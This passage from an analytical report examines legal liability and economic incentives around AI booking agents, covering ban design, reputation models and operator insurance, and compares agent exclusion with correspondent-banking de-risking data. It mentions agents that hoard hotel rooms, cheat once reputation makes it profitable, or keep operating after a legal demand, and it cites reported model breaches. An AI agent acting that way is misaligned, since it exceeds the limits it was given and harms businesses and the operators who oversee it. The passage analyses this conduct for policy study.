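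Wilson Sonsini mentions two other claims that could still be brought against companies behind agents. One is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with somebody's property, including a computer. California requires that the interference damage the system or impair how it works, and 60,000 reservations spread over a month and many hotels are unlikely to slow a booking server. The other is interference with business relations, which in California generally requires that the defendant knew it was disrupting the business and did something independently wrongful, such as reserving rooms under false names.

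Product liability could make the supplier of the agent software responsible. If the software holds spare rooms by default, a claimant could argue that its design is defective. But American courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and product liability also usually doesn't cover purely financial losses. A patient injured by a fault in an agent that orders medicine would have a much stronger claim than Alder has.

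### New statutes and bills

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". They may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else shares the fault. The travel company couldn't argue that the agent came up with the six reservations on its own, but it could argue that the supplier had set the default and never mentioned it. The statute creates no new claim, so Alder would still have to prove everything else.

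The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products, expressly including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Like sanctions law in many cases, it imposes strict liability, which does not depend on fault or knowledge. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts can presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control. An operator that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability.

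But the directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, and it excludes property used exclusively for work, so it would not help Alder. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants who rely on fault by having courts presume, under certain conditions, a link between a defendant's carelessness and what its AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, so each country's own law still governs these claims.

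The White House prefers to deal with AI harms through lawsuits, and two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would have opposite effects on such lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and, in some circumstances, against the companies that deploy their systems. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish specified information about those tools. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

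A statute's wording cannot show whether it makes companies more careful. Testing this for AB 316 would require comparing how often agents caused harm before and after January 2026, preferably with similar agents outside the law's reach as a control group. The Perplexity dispute gives limited but discouraging evidence about threats of liability. According to Amazon, even a formal legal demand didn't stop Perplexity.

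### Terms that pass the loss to users

Companies can also use contracts to decide in advance who bears a loss. Amazon's letter accused Perplexity of giving itself broad rights in its terms to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. The customer agreement of Robinhood, an online broker, makes customers responsible for safeguarding their login details and monitoring access to their accounts. A customer who gives those details to an agent that then sells the wrong shares therefore has a weaker claim against Robinhood.

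Federal rules can limit such terms, but they may not help someone who has deliberately let an agent in. Regulation E caps a consumer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers out of a bank account. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorized. Regulators wrote that rule with people in mind, and it is uncertain whether it applies to software. If it does, a customer who stops using an agent without telling the bank could still be liable for the agent's next mistake. That gives some legal support to Jamie Dimon's warning that responsibility may shift to customers.

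These terms bind only the people who accept them. The travel company's contract with its supplier may decide which of them finally pays Alder, but it can't take away any claim Alder has against either. The Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers to use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. Contract terms therefore protect a company much less when its agent harms strangers than when it harms the company's own customers.

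### What a refusal changes

Alder's decision to disable the agent's account doesn't make the travel company liable. A business may usually choose whom it deals with, subject to its contracts and to discrimination and competition law. The companies that Cedar shut out along with the travel company would have trouble suing anyone, because Cedar was probably entitled to refuse them and their loss is purely financial.

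A refusal can still matter legally because it can alert the operator to a problem, and reasonable care depends on what a company knows or ought to know. Under a well-known test, from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a cap on held rooms would cost the travel company $5,000 to build, and the hotels stand to lose $200,000. If the company reasonably puts the chance of that loss at 1 in 100, the expected harm is $2,000, and leaving out the cap isn't negligent on this test. Then Alder writes to the company, enclosing its booking records. It is now almost certain that the losses will continue, and the same $5,000 would prevent nearly $200,000 of expected harm, so leaving out the cap has become negligent on this test even though the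 agent hasn't changed.

How much an operator can learn from a refusal depends on the reasons given for it. An operator can identify the fault from Alder's records, but not from a silent block like the one eBay applied to Muse, or from a default ban on all agents. After a block or ban of that kind, a careful operator would at most have to ask why its agent had stopped working.

The travel company also can't claim that it knew nothing before Alder's letter arrived. Its own accounts showed the mass cancellations every month, and a court could well decide that it should have noticed. The letter establishes what the company knew and from what date, which is often hard to prove. Purely financial losses would remain hard to recover through negligence, so a contract claim would still be Alder's best option. The letter could help with an interference claim, where knowledge matters, if Alder could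 also show independently wrongful conduct.

Notice also has to reach whoever can make the repair. If the supplier's software holds spare rooms by default, Alder's letter to the travel company does not notify the supplier. The travel company would be wise to forward it, to get the default changed and to have evidence if the supplier does nothing. Once the supplier has the letter, it knows about a fault that may affect all its clients, including the dozen that Cedar has already shut out.

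If the travel company responds by opening a new account at Alder under another name, it will be worse off than if it had done nothing. Amazon lost its case against Perplexity because the visits came from customers' browsers. The travel company has no such defense when the agent runs on the company's own servers and contacts Alder directly. "Whoever" in the anti-hacking statute includes companies, and Alder has told this one to stay out, so its position is much closer to *Power Ventures* than to Perplexity's.

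## Economic theory of exclusion and operator liability

When a banned travel company returns under another name, Alder can sue it only after recognizing it. Until then, Alder's ban covers only the abandoned name. Economists were studying such identity changes in the early days of online auctions. A ban deters misconduct only if the banned party stays out long enough to lose more than it gained.

### How long a ban has to last

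Suppose the travel company knows that hoarding rooms breaks Alder's terms and is deciding whether to do it anyway. Hoarding would bring a one-time gain of $60,000. The company's future business with Alder is worth $200,000. Coming back under a new identity would cost $35,000, mostly in business lost while the new account builds up a record.

If Alder excludes only the agent, the company pays the $35,000, returns, and is still $25,000 ahead. Better detection wouldn't help, because hoarding is profitable even if Alder catches it every time.

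If Alder excludes the operator and the company cannot return, getting caught costs it $200,000. Hoarding then pays only if the chance of detection multiplied by $200,000 is less than $60,000, so the ban deters hoarding once that chance exceeds 30%.

But the company's owners may well be able to return by registering a second company. If that costs $35,000, excluding the operator works no better than excluding the agent. A ban costs an operator its future business or the price of returning, whichever is smaller. With a 50% chance of detection, returning would have to cost more than $120,000 to deter hoarding. Certificates that tie each agent to a verified operator are one way to raise that price.

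A ban that the company can't get around need not be permanent to deter hoarding. Suppose the $200,000 is $10,000 a month for 20 months, ignoring interest. A three-month suspension would cost the company only $30,000, so it would hoard and accept the suspension. A ban of just over six months would be enough if Alder caught every case, but it would have to last more than a year if Alder caught half of them.

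Alder will also ban some honest operators by mistake. If it permanently bans 5% of them, each honest operator has an expected loss of $10,000 (5% of $200,000) and can't reduce it by behaving better. Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because honest operators can lose the $200,000 too. The expected loss from hoarding now has to exceed the expected loss from honesty by $60,000, so the chance of detection has to be above 35% instead of 30%. If Alder catches half of all hoarders, a 14-month ban still deters hoarding and lowers the honest operator's expected loss to $7,000.

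### Distrust of newcomers

Alder could also discourage resets by treating every new account badly. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) worked out how much this harms people who really are new.

In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two cheaters get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. In every period some members leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

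If nobody can change names, members can cheat anyone who cheated in the previous period, and this threat keeps almost everyone cooperating. If members can change names freely, one can cheat, gain the extra point and return as a newcomer. Members can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means that a newcomer who meets an established member has to cooperate, even though the established member sometimes cheats.

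Cheating a cooperator gains one extra point, while a cheated newcomer gets two points less than from mutual cooperation. For the dues to be large enough, established members therefore need to cheat newcomers somewhat more than half the time. If a tenth of the members leave each period, Friedman and Resnick's formula gives about 58%. At that rate, the population as a whole gets about 95% of what full cooperation would bring.

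Trusting newcomers and punishing everybody only after somebody cheats would be kinder, but in a large population somebody will cheat by mistake in nearly every period, so the punishment would almost never stop. Friedman and Resnick proved that, given occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than dues. Honest newcomers will therefore suffer even if established members are entirely reasonable, because nobody can tell honest newcomers from returning cheaters.

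For a booking agent, the dues might be prepayment or a low limit on reservations. Dues can also take the form of suspicion. Friedman and Resnick quote an account of a scam in an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterward, members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents of premature babies, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers.

An entry fee is less wasteful than dues because somebody receives the money and no booking has to go wrong. But a fee high enough to restrain a rich participant may keep out a poor one. A hotel that charged every new agent $60,000 would deter our travel company but lose every small travel agency. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each person can get only once for a given community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed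 envelope with carbon paper inside. Members can then stay anonymous but can't start again under a new identifier. This would be harder to arrange for operators because one owner can register many companies, so the intermediary would have to trace each company to its owner.

### When a good record makes cheating more tempting

A reset also destroys the record attached to the old name, and the prospect of losing a good record ought to restrain an agent. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows that a good record can also have the opposite effect.

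The model describes an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is the agent's average rating, and the maturity is how much evidence supports that rating, with recent evidence counting most. Together they determine how much business the agent attracts. In the numerical examples, business is the square root of the product of level and maturity. An agent with perfect ratings gets a fifth of the maximum business at a maturity of 0.04 and four fifths at 0.64.

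In each period the agent either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee on the business the agent handles. The agent also chooses how much effort to put into quality, and more effort improves its later ratings. Cheating lets it take a much larger share of that business once, after which it pays the reset cost and starts again with almost no reputation. The agent cheats if the money it can take now plus the value of starting over exceeds the value of staying honest.

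A better reputation attracts more business, so it raises both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could take. Gatta and colleagues compare the two exactly for the limiting case in which reputations hardly change from one period to the next. In their main example, the honest fee is 6% of the business handled and a cheater can take 70%. If the agent values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's, earning the 6% fee forever is worth 60% of one period's business, which is less than the 70% it could take, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. If the agent values each period's income at 95% of the previous period's, the fees are worth 120%, and a better reputation makes cheating less tempting.

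Alder therefore shouldn't rely on a long clean record alone, especially if the operator may soon leave the market. Alder can limit the gain from cheating by capping the number of rooms that even a trusted agent may hold.

The model also gives Alder a reason to close a cheating agent's account instead of leaving a bad review. An agent that keeps its name after a bad review also keeps the maturity of its record, and can still attract business despite its lower rating. Forcing it to start again destroys more value. When Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically, a forced restart generally left fewer combinations of rating level and maturity at which cheating was profitable than a bad review did. A forced restart matters most to an agent with a long record, because a new agent has almost nothing to rebuild.

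Alder could also demand a deposit that the operator forfeits if its agent cheats. If tying up money costs the impatient agent from before 3% of the deposit each period, a deposit of 10% of the business handled makes cheating worth 60% of that business and honest fees, after the cost of the deposit, worth 57%, so temptation still grows with reputation. A 20% deposit reduces the gain from cheating to 50% and the value of honest work to 54%, so a better reputation now restrains the agent.

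But the 20% deposit costs an honest agent a tenth of its fee. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never leads agents that always stay honest to put more effort into quality, and may lead them to put in less. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. Somebody also has to decide when an operator has forfeited its deposit, and Alder would have a clear conflict of interest in deciding this for its own bookings.

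### Making the operator pay

Damages can deter an operator that doesn't care about future business, as long as it has money to lose. The agent owns nothing, so a judgment against it would achieve nothing. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness. Applied to AI agents, it would make the operator pay even if the operator had done nothing wrong.

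The economic argument for holding the deploying organization liable rests on the limits of the wrongdoer's assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a party with $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 as liability for $30,000, since it can't pay more. It therefore takes too little care. It may also take up activities it would avoid if it had to bear the full loss.

Suppose a small operator's agent has a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and a $4,000 safeguard would lower the chance to 4%. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $6,000 of expected loss. Under strict liability, an operator with $100,000 in assets would buy it. An operator with $50,000 would save only $3,000 in expected payments, so it would not buy the safeguard.

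A negligence rule does better here. The operator with $50,000 can escape all liability by buying the $4,000 safeguard, which saves it an expected payment of $5,000. But the rule also fails if the operator has only $30,000, because its expected payment without the safeguard is then $3,000, less than the safeguard costs.

Compulsory insurance can solve the problem if the insurer can see how careful the operator is. A fair premium would be $10,000 without the safeguard and $4,000 with it, so the operator would buy the safeguard. If the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard is in place, it charges the same either way, and the operator has no reason to buy it. Shavell points out that this can be worse than having no insurance, since an uninsured operator at least risks its own assets. An insurer could easily check that software caps the number of rooms an agent holds, but it would be harder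 to check whether staff read the agent's warnings.

Lawmakers could instead require every operator to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such a rule can improve care but may also keep out people with few assets whose activity would be worthwhile. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, but because accidents are rare, its expected damage might be only $100,000. An owner who could pay only $100,000 might still run the plant responsibly, but a $2 million minimum would exclude them. Requiring large deposits for AI agents could likewise keep out operators with few assets whose agents would be worthwhile.

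Making another company liable also helps if that company has assets at stake and can control the conduct, which are Shavell's two conditions. The travel company's software supplier can control the conduct if its software holds spare rooms by default. But if the travel company wrote the faulty instructions itself, the supplier may have had no practical way to stop the hoarding, and making the supplier pay would mostly raise its prices.

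Exclusion has a similar limit, because it can't take more from an operator than the value of its future business. An operator that expects only $20,000 of further business from Alder will not give up a $60,000 gain to keep it. Damages might still deter that operator if it owns a valuable office building. A startup with no savings and a promising future may care more about a ban than about damages.

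### How liability can punish monitoring

Vicarious liability should make an operator monitor its agents. But monitoring also produces evidence, and *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) shows how that evidence can leave a company worse off than if it had not monitored.

Suppose the penalty for misconduct is 100. If an operator doesn't monitor its agent, the agent has a 10% chance of misconduct and the misconduct has a 20% chance of being detected, so the operator's expected penalty is 2. Monitoring lowers the chance of misconduct to 6% but raises the chance of detection to 60%, because it creates logs, so the expected penalty rises to 3.6. Monitoring therefore nearly doubles the operator's expected penalty even though it prevents two fifths of the misconduct.

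A bigger penalty discourages monitoring even more. With a penalty of 1,000, the operator expects to pay 20 without monitoring and 36 with it, so keeping logs adds 16 to its expected payment, up from 1.6.

Halving the penalty for operators that report their own misconduct lowers the expected payment to 1.8, assuming that operators that monitor also report every case that would have been detected. Sanctions authorities offer such reductions. But an operator that doesn't monitor expects to pay 2, so it would spend at most 0.2 on monitoring. If each act of misconduct does 100 of harm, monitoring prevents 4 of expected harm, so most of the monitoring worth doing still wouldn't happen. Operators would spend up to 2 if monitoring and reporting removed the penalty entirely, but victims would then need another source of compensation.

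An operator that has already found a fault also has to decide whether to admit it. Reporting the fault costs 50 for certain. Hiding it costs 100 if it comes out anyway and nothing otherwise, so reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. The discount for reporting therefore works better when counterparties keep good records of their own, which make discovery more likely.

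Exclusion also discourages operators from disclosing faults. If Alder bans any operator whose agent has misbehaved, the travel company would be foolish to send Alder its logs. Anthropic's public report of its models' three breaches gave other companies a reason to refuse those models. Automatic exclusion would make the next developer less willing to look for breaches. Alder would do better to offer a shorter ban to operators that report a fault before Alder finds it.

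### Penalties for missing something

Governments can penalize third parties that fail to spot misconduct as well as the party behind it, as they do with banks that miss money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the fines on third parties get too high.

In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transfer. It then sees either an alarming or a reassuring sign, neither fully reliable, and decides whether to file a report. The government can't see the sign, only whether the bank reported, and uses this to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

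Suppose 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and each transfer shows either an alarming or a reassuring sign, which is right 80% of the time. The alarming sign appears on 80 laundering transfers and 180 innocent ones, so about 31% of alarming transfers are laundering. Of the 740 transfers with a reassuring sign, 20 are laundering, or just under 3%.

Suppose a report costs the bank $50 to file, and the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering. If we ignore the cost of examining transfers, it's worth reporting the alarming ones when the fine is above $1,625, and the reassuring ones too when it is above $18,500. At that point the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, so a reported transfer is no more likely to be laundering than one picked at random. In Takáts's model, this is worse than having no fines and no reports, because the bank has paid to produce useless information.

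He proposes lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period without fines for banks that report well. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because greater harm justifies more government investigation. More investigation by itself puts more pressure on the bank, since a missed case is more likely to be discovered.

American figures from the period fit the model. Fines by the Treasury's financial crime unit for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money laundering prosecutions fell after 1999. Takáts has to assume that laundering stayed roughly constant, which is hard to establish because it is done in secret.

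Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found a more encouraging result in Italy. They compared banks' reporting before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. Stronger enforcement can therefore produce useful reports, at least up to a point. But an inspection isn't the same as a fine for each missed case, so the result doesn't rule out Takáts's prediction about very high fines.

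The comparison with websites that block too many agents is only partly right. A report informs somebody else, whereas a block protects the website directly, even if nobody learns from it. Blocking also loses the website a customer, which discourages excessive blocking much as Takáts's reporting fee discourages excessive reporting.

Suppose Cedar earns $40 from a completed stay and loses $200 when an agent drops a room too late to resell it. Cedar should accept a booking if the chance of a drop is below one in six. If a regulator also fined Cedar $1,800 for each dropped booking, Cedar would refuse any booking with more than about a 2% chance of a drop. Most of the refused bookings could be good. The penalty would make Cedar refuse far too many bookings, even though it loses a sale each time.

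Takáts's point about buried information applies once hotels share their blocks. If Alder lists every agent it refuses and Birch relies on the list, Alder's excessive caution makes the list useless to Birch. That caution also does more damage than a needless bank report usually would, because the bank's customer may never notice the report, while a traveler whose agent is listed can't book a room.

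### Punishing the whole group

One defense of group sanctions such as Cedar's is that members often know more about one another than an outsider does. If the group suffers for one member's misconduct, the others have a reason to prevent it. Defenders also doubt that a member who could have stopped the misconduct but did nothing is entirely innocent.

The strength of that incentive depends on the size of the group. Say 13 companies use the software, each has a 5% chance of a fault, and Cedar notices every fault. Each company's business with Cedar is worth $200,000. If Cedar excludes only the company at fault, eliminating its own risk of a fault is worth $10,000 to each company. If Cedar excludes all 13 whenever any one of them has a fault, a company with no risk of its own still has a 46% chance of being excluded for someone else's fault, so eliminating its own risk is worth only about $5,400.

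On the other hand, each company now also has a reason to spend up to about $5,400 on preventing a fault at one of the others, which it would not have under individual exclusion. If the companies can easily watch and correct one another, the group may take more care. With 100 companies, however, at least one is almost certain to have a fault, and care is worth only about $60 to each company, so each has little reason to spend money on it.

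Cedar's group also doesn't meet the practical conditions. Its members are separate businesses that may not know who else uses the software, and they can't inspect one another's settings or throw anyone out. If the supplier can see how all its clients have set up their agents, it could change the default or drop a client that keeps hoarding. Cedar's ban could therefore work by making the dozen careful companies complain to the supplier. But Cedar could achieve much the same by telling the supplier which default to change and by when, without excluding companies that had already set their own limits.

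Group sanctions can also encourage people who know who the culprit is to keep quiet, lie, or even plot with others to lie, as Dillbary (2021) warns in *The Case Against Collective Liability*. If the supplier knew that exposing one careless client would get all 13 excluded, it would have a strong reason to handle the matter privately or ignore it.

### What the results depend on

The travel company in the $60,000 example hoards on purpose, whereas in the original case the hoarding was an oversight. The threat of a ban can't deter hoarding that the operator doesn't know about, but it can make the operator look harder for faults in general. That effect is closer to Shavell's model of care than to a model of cheating.

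Operators also act on their own estimate of the chance of detection. If Alder catches 40% of hoarders but the travel company thinks it catches 20%, the company expects to lose only $40,000 and goes ahead. To deter the company, Alder would have to publicize its enforcement as well as carry it out.

Another demanding assumption in Friedman and Resnick's model is that everyone can see everything a name has done. A real hotel mostly sees its own bookings. If Birch never hears about Alder's ban, the travel company risks only its business with Alder. If hotels shared records, the company would have more business at risk, but Alder's mistakes would also spread to every hotel that relied on those records.

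The models suggest that cheating becomes less attractive when resets cost more and detection improves, and that wrongful bans hurt honest operators. But nobody has measured the numbers that determine the size of these effects for AI agents. Gatta and colleagues chose their 70% and 6% to illustrate the mechanism, and describe their theoretical results as mostly qualitative. In the hotel example, banning only the agent could never deter hoarding when a reset cost $35,000. If a reset cost $70,000, the same ban would deter hoarding as long as Alder caught more than about 86% of cases.

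## Data on banks cut off by their correspondents

Nobody has measured the harm from refusing to deal with AI agents, but economists have measured some of the harm from cutting off banks. Since about 2011, large international banks have closed many of the accounts they held for smaller foreign banks. Such closures are called de-risking when a bank ends relationships with whole categories of clients to avoid a risk instead of managing it. After a closure, the smaller bank's customers struggle to pay suppliers abroad, even though most of them have done nothing wrong.

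### How a payment crosses a border

Suppose a furniture maker in Sarajevo owes $40,000 to a timber company in Ohio. The furniture maker's bank has no branch in the United States, so it keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York. The New York bank is the correspondent and the Sarajevo bank is the respondent.

When the furniture maker tells its Sarajevo bank to pay, the bank takes the equivalent of $40,000 in Bosnian marks from the furniture maker's account. It sends an instruction to the New York bank, usually through SWIFT, a network that carries messages between banks but no money. The New York bank takes $40,000 out of the Sarajevo bank's dollar account and sends it to the timber company's bank through the American payment system. If the furniture maker later sells chairs in Ohio, the buyer's payment arrives through the same dollar account.

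Correspondents also help with letters of credit. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay an exporter once the exporter produces documents showing the goods have shipped, so two companies can trade without having to trust each other.

The Sarajevo bank has to know who owns the furniture maker, what it sells and whether a $40,000 payment makes sense for it. The New York bank checks the Sarajevo bank. It sees the furniture maker only as a name, an account number and perhaps an invoice number, but it still compares the names with sanctions lists and looks for unusual payments. Every bank in the chain does its own checks, as Smets (2025) explains in *Cross-border payments*, a speech for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The banks duplicate much of one another's work, and if a late check finds a problem, they have to undo the earlier steps.

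### Knowing the customer's customers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, divides responsibility in the same way. Before opening an account for a foreign bank, a correspondent must find out what business that bank does, how good its reputation and supervision are, and whether anyone has investigated it for laundering. The correspondent must also assess the bank's controls, get a senior manager's approval and understand each bank's responsibilities.

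The Sarajevo bank is still responsible for knowing the furniture maker. The FATF said explicitly in its 2016 guidance that correspondents don't have to investigate their respondents' customers. But if those customers can use the correspondent's account directly, the correspondent must satisfy itself that the respondent has checked them and can supply the details on request. A new European Union regulation also requires extra checks on respondent banks, and The Payments Association's *Beyond de-risking* describes these as matching the FATF's expectations.

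Correspondents feared that regulators would hold them responsible for their customers' customers anyway. Suppose the furniture maker normally sends $40,000 a quarter and suddenly sends $900,000 to a new company in Dubai. The New York bank should ask the Sarajevo bank about the payment. If the New York bank accepts a vague answer and the money turns out to be a bribe, an examiner will want to know why it didn't ask more. A bank that handles thousands of such payments a day can't easily tell in advance how many questions are enough.

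American regulators tried to reassure banks in August 2016. They said that they did not generally expect banks to investigate a foreign bank's customers, and that banks corrected about 95% of compliance failings without any penalty. But a correspondent could still avoid the risk entirely by closing the account. Very large fines, which in Takáts's model lead banks to report far too many transfers, make closing the account more attractive.

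### What the payment data show

The best counts come from SWIFT messages. The number of active correspondents fell by about 22% between 2011 and 2019, and the number of corridors by about 12%, according to *New correspondent banking data* (2020) from the CPMI, a committee of central banks hosted by the BIS. An active correspondent is a bank abroad that has received messages from banks in a given country. A corridor is a route from one country to another along which banks have sent payment messages, with each direction counted separately.

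Over the same period, the number of payment messages rose by 45% and their total value by 22%. The 22% fall in correspondents is measured by counting each corridor separately, so a large bank that withdraws from ten corridors is recorded as ten losses, even though it is still in business.

Northern America lost 13% of its active correspondents, Latin America lost 34%, and small island states and dependent territories lost an average of 41%. On average, banks in the Caribbean had direct links to about a third fewer foreign countries than before, and banks in Melanesia had direct links to 40% fewer. Yet payments often grew in places that lost many links. Vanuatu, for example, lost 58% of its foreign banking partners while the value of its payments rose by 65%.

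In October 2025 Smets was still using figures that ended in 2022. They showed correspondent banking shrinking in every region while payment volumes kept rising. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* reports that it shrank by about a quarter between 2011 and 2022, and that the decline has slowed.

Message counts can rise even when payments become harder to make. If the Sarajevo bank loses its New York account, it may route dollars through a bank in Vienna, and a payment that used to need one cross-border message then needs two. Longer routes could explain some of the growth in the number of messages and in their recorded value.

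The average cost for migrants to send money home fell from about 9% of the amount sent in 2011 to 6.9% in 2019, although many people had expected de-risking to raise it. Smets gives 6.5% for a $200 transfer in early 2025. These figures count against a worldwide crisis. But BIS research has found that payments cost more in countries with fewer correspondents, so prices might have fallen further if the correspondents had stayed.

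The losses were only loosely related to misconduct. The value of payments fell by about 80% in both Cyprus and Latvia, where money laundering scandals are a likely explanation. In 2019 many small islands joined the list of territories with the steepest losses of correspondents, and CPMI observes that most of these had very poor scores for perceived corruption from Transparency International. But Denmark, Finland and Norway, which are among the least corrupt countries, lost correspondents too. The loss of a correspondent is therefore weak evidence that a country's banks have done something wrong, and even weaker evidence against any one of their customers.

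### Exporters whose banks lost a correspondent

In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) traced how banks' loss of correspondents affected individual companies in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They used surveys of 23 banks to find out which had lost correspondents and when, and combined the answers with company accounts from 2011 to 2020.

The researchers paired each affected exporter with an unaffected one in the same country and industry that had similar export revenue, assets and productivity, then compared how the two groups' exports changed. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of losing a correspondent with the effects of everything else that happened to exporters in those years. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, the unaffected exporters show roughly what would have happened to the others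 if their correspondents had stayed.

The newest detailed results compare companies whose main bank lost a correspondent with companies whose main bank did not. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas, reports that an affected company's likelihood of continuing to export fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 points after four years. By then its export revenue was 57% lower than that of similar companies. Small and young companies suffered most, as did customers of banks that started with few correspondents.

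Some companies made up for the lost exports by selling more at home, but many others had lower total revenue, laid off workers or closed. The column doesn't give the number of closures. *Broken Relationships*, the version by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues due to be published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, also reports closures.

The figures for jobs come from the 2023 version, which mainly compared towns. It counted an exporter as affected if any bank branch in its town had lost a correspondent, whether or not the exporter used that bank. Within a year, exporters in affected towns employed 3.3% fewer people than similar exporters elsewhere, and after four years they employed 11.8% fewer. When the researchers instead compared companies by their main bank, they again found job losses, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure of.

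The size of the long-run effect on exports is also uncertain. The estimated fall in the likelihood of exporting was 35.2 points after four years in the comparison of towns, but 19.8 points in the later comparison by main bank. Both estimates are large, but they measure different things, and the comparison of towns may also reflect other local problems.

There is fairly good evidence that the affected companies weren't already in decline. In the main analysis, the two groups' exports followed similar paths before the cutoff, and the size and productivity of a town's companies did not predict whether its banks would lose a correspondent. An alternative statistical method found small differences beforehand, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

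Even exporters in unaffected towns became slightly less likely to export when many others in their industry were affected. Borchert and colleagues suggest that some foreign buyers responded by moving all their orders to another country. If so, the comparison understates the harm, because some companies in the comparison group were harmed too.

A separate analysis compared trade growth in 17 countries in the year before and the year after June 2014, when US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas a record $8.9 billion for breaching sanctions. The fine was a sudden change in American enforcement, and it led correspondents everywhere to reconsider their risks. In countries that had lost many correspondents, export growth ended up 8 percentage points lower, and import growth 24 points lower, than if it had changed as it did in countries that had lost few.

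This analysis is less reliable than the company data because many other things happened in 2014, including Russia's first attack on Ukraine, although the results held when the researchers left out Russia and Ukraine as trading partners. The researchers also measured lost correspondents from 2011 to 2016, so some of the losses came before the fine and can't have been a response to it.

### How totals can rise while exporters fail

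According to Charity & Security Network's summary of a World Bank report on eight countries, cutting off banks from their correspondents had limited overall economic effects but often intense effects on particular banks.

For example, suppose ten large exporters each sell $9.5 million abroad and 100 small ones each sell $50,000, for a total of $100 million. Over four years, the large exporters increase their sales by 10%, while half of the small ones stop exporting because their banks lose their correspondents. Total exports rise to $107 million, even though 50 of the 110 exporters have lost their foreign customers.

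The 57% fall in export revenue is consistent with this. In the 2023 version, the researchers measured revenue on a logarithmic scale, which gives a small exporter as much weight as a large one. If the later estimate uses the same scale, 57% is the fall for a typical affected exporter, and the region's total exports could have fallen by far less or even grown.

Totals can also hide widespread harm. If a country's exports grow by 7% when they would otherwise have grown by 15%, the trade figures still show a healthy increase, and nobody sees the missing 8 points without a comparison. Rising totals therefore rule out a collapse in payments, but they don't show that de-risking was harmless outside a few islands.

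### Did money laundering rules cause it?

In a World Bank survey from 2014 and 2015, 95% of large international banks gave money laundering concerns as a reason for cutting correspondent relationships, compared with 48% of banking authorities and 19% of local and regional banks. Authorities and smaller banks more often pointed to profits and changes in business strategy.

The International Monetary Fund traced the decline to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, several years before the largest fines. New capital rules after the crisis made correspondent banking less profitable for reasons unrelated to crime. The Fund calculated in 2016 that breaches of rules on money laundering and terrorist financing accounted for only 16% of banks' total misconduct fines. Some critics argue that banks used the threat of leaving to get lighter regulation. Regulators did start to pay more attention to the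 rules' unintended consequences, but they might have done so even if the banks had no such plan.

Respondent banks later gave answers closer to those of the large banks. In late 2019, Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 respondent banks in 28 economies. The most common explanation, at 37%, was that the business didn't justify the cost of the additional checks. Another 32% said correspondents had left because of stricter enforcement, and only 3% mentioned weaker demand from customers. The study also found that correspondent banking became steadily more concentrated after 2014, though concentration had hardly changed in the previous two years. This timing fits a response to stricter enforcement better than a delayed reaction to the financial crisis.

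Much of the disagreement comes from treating cost and regulation as rival explanations. TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking* reports that checking a small respondent costs about as much as checking a large one. For example, a correspondent might earn $60,000 a year from a small respondent and $600,000 from a large one, and spend $30,000 a year checking each. If stricter enforcement raises the cost of checking to $90,000 each, the correspondent keeps the large respondent and drops the small one, which would now lose it $30,000 a year. The correspondent can then truthfully blame the stricter enforcement, even though the regulator is also right that the account was unprofitable.

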